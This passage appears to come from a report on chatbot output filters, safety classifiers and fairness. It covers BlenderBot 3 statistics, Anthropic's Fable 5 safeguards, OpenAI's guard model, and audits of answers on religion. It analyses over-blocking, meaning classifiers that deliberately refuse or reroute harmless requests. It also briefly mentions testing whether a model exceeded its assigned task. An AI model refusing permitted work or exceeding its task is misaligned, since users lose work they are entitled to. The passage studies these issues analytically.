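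Two other measurements come from the website, where the filters were running. Users marked about 6 of the smaller model's 15,088 messages (0.04 per cent) and about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 (0.16 per cent) as rude or inappropriate. The researchers collected the two sets at different times and warn against comparing them. Users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7 per cent of the largest model's messages, so they may have left some offensive ones unmarked.

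The researchers also counted gendered words in these conversations as a simple measure of distributional harm. In the smaller model's conversations, 0.14 per cent of words were female and 0.33 per cent were male. In the largest model's, the shares were 0.52 and 0.41 per cent. The balance was better, but the figures do not show whether the filter contributed. The change of model or users choosing different topics could explain the whole difference, and there is no count of gendered words in the replies before filtering to check this against.

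Shuster and colleagues also report a comparison of re-ranking with DIRECTOR, a form of guided decoding. Both methods were trained on judgements of whether a reply was good or bad. With BlenderBot 2, the share of good replies rose from 33.2 per cent to 36.1 per cent with re-ranking and to 37.8 per cent with DIRECTOR. Neither method improved people's overall ratings of the conversations. The public version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use DIRECTOR.

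### Filters in current systems

The most prominent filters in Anthropic's 2026 models target dangerous knowledge more than insults. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 runs without these safeguards.

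Fable 5's safeguards can pass a flagged request to Opus, Anthropic's less capable model, instead of refusing it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the safeguards send users back to Opus about 5 per cent of the time. By the formula for replacement, this should preserve more variety than a fixed message, because Opus can write many different answers, though the user may get a worse one.

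At the launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. It planned to reduce these false positives with later updates. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, although it chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

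Anthropic defines a false positive here as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which covers blocking any harmless text. If Anthropic deliberately includes some harmless requests in its safety margin, blocking them does not count as a false positive. The number of false positives could therefore fall while the number of blocked harmless requests stayed the same.

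The 5 per cent figure is the share of all requests that trigger the safeguards, not the false positive rate, but it limits how high the false positive rate can be. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguards catch all of them, 4.9 per cent of all requests are harmless but trigger the safeguards anyway. If dangerous requests are more common and the safeguards still catch them all, the false positive rate is lower.

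OpenAI's public documents emphasise refusals by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The tests included difficult requests from real use and from people trying to break the safeguards. The model also applies stricter limits for users under 18 more consistently. However, a model's refusals differ from the mistakes of a filter that checks its answers.

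OpenAI has also released a guard model that other developers can run. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) has sections on the model's classification performance, its performance in different languages, and fairness and bias. The report treats fairness as one of the general safety challenges, separately from classification performance. To find out whether such a filter harms a particular group, a developer needs classification error rates for each group.

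### Tests with and without the filters

A fairness test shows what users receive only if the filters are running during the test. Anthropic says it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes as the same model as Fable 5.1 without the added classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly reports a result for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, in a test of whether the model went beyond its assigned task.

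Developers have good reason to test a model without its filter, because the results show how the model behaves if the filter fails and can reveal problems that the filter would hide until someone found a way around it. But these results can understate or overstate how unequally the filtered service treats different groups. A model might discuss two religions equally well, while a classifier blocks more of the harmless answers about one of them. Or a model might write more insults about one group, and the classifier might remove them all.

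To measure output diversity, a developer would have to generate many answers to the same prompt with the filters on and off, and compare their wording, their meaning and the groups they mention. Neither kind of result would provide that comparison. The BlenderBot 3 word counts cover only a small part of it, and only with the filters on.

### What outsiders cannot learn

An average error or trigger rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 2 per cent of requests come from users of one dialect, and a filter flags 20 per cent of those requests and 4.7 per cent of all others. The overall rate is about 5 per cent, close to the 4.7 per cent it would be without the first group.

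Published figures suggest that a safeguard's triggers can be highly concentrated in a few organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that one of Fable 5's safeguards triggers on 0.03 per cent of queries and affects 0.1 per cent of organisations. If all organisations sent the same number of queries, the safeguard would act on 30 per cent of queries from the affected ones. Organisations differ greatly in size, so the real share could be much lower. Still, random triggers would be spread far more widely, since an organisation with 1,000 queries would have about a one in four chance of seeing at least one. The figures do not identify the affected organisations or show how many triggers were mistakes.

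The filters can also change after the tests. Anthropic said it would update Fable 5's safeguards after the launch, so a false positive rate measured in the first week might be out of date a month later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safeguards as largely the same as those in two earlier system cards, so readers have to consult those cards and cannot tell from the description what changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which is more than Perspective offered, but the log records changes to the document rather than to the filters.

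Outsiders can test the finished service, as the audits of guard models and moderation services did. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested current commercial models on religion, a subject that Zo avoided. The researchers asked about converting from one religion to another, then reversed the two religions and compared how positive the answers were. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than others. The researchers don't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to new members and in what they demand of them.

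Such a test also can't show whether the difference comes from the training data, from post-training or from a filter that removed some answers before the researchers saw them. Anyone can test the filter's effect on an open model with an open guard model by repeating the questions with the filter on and off, but only the developer of a closed service can make that comparison.
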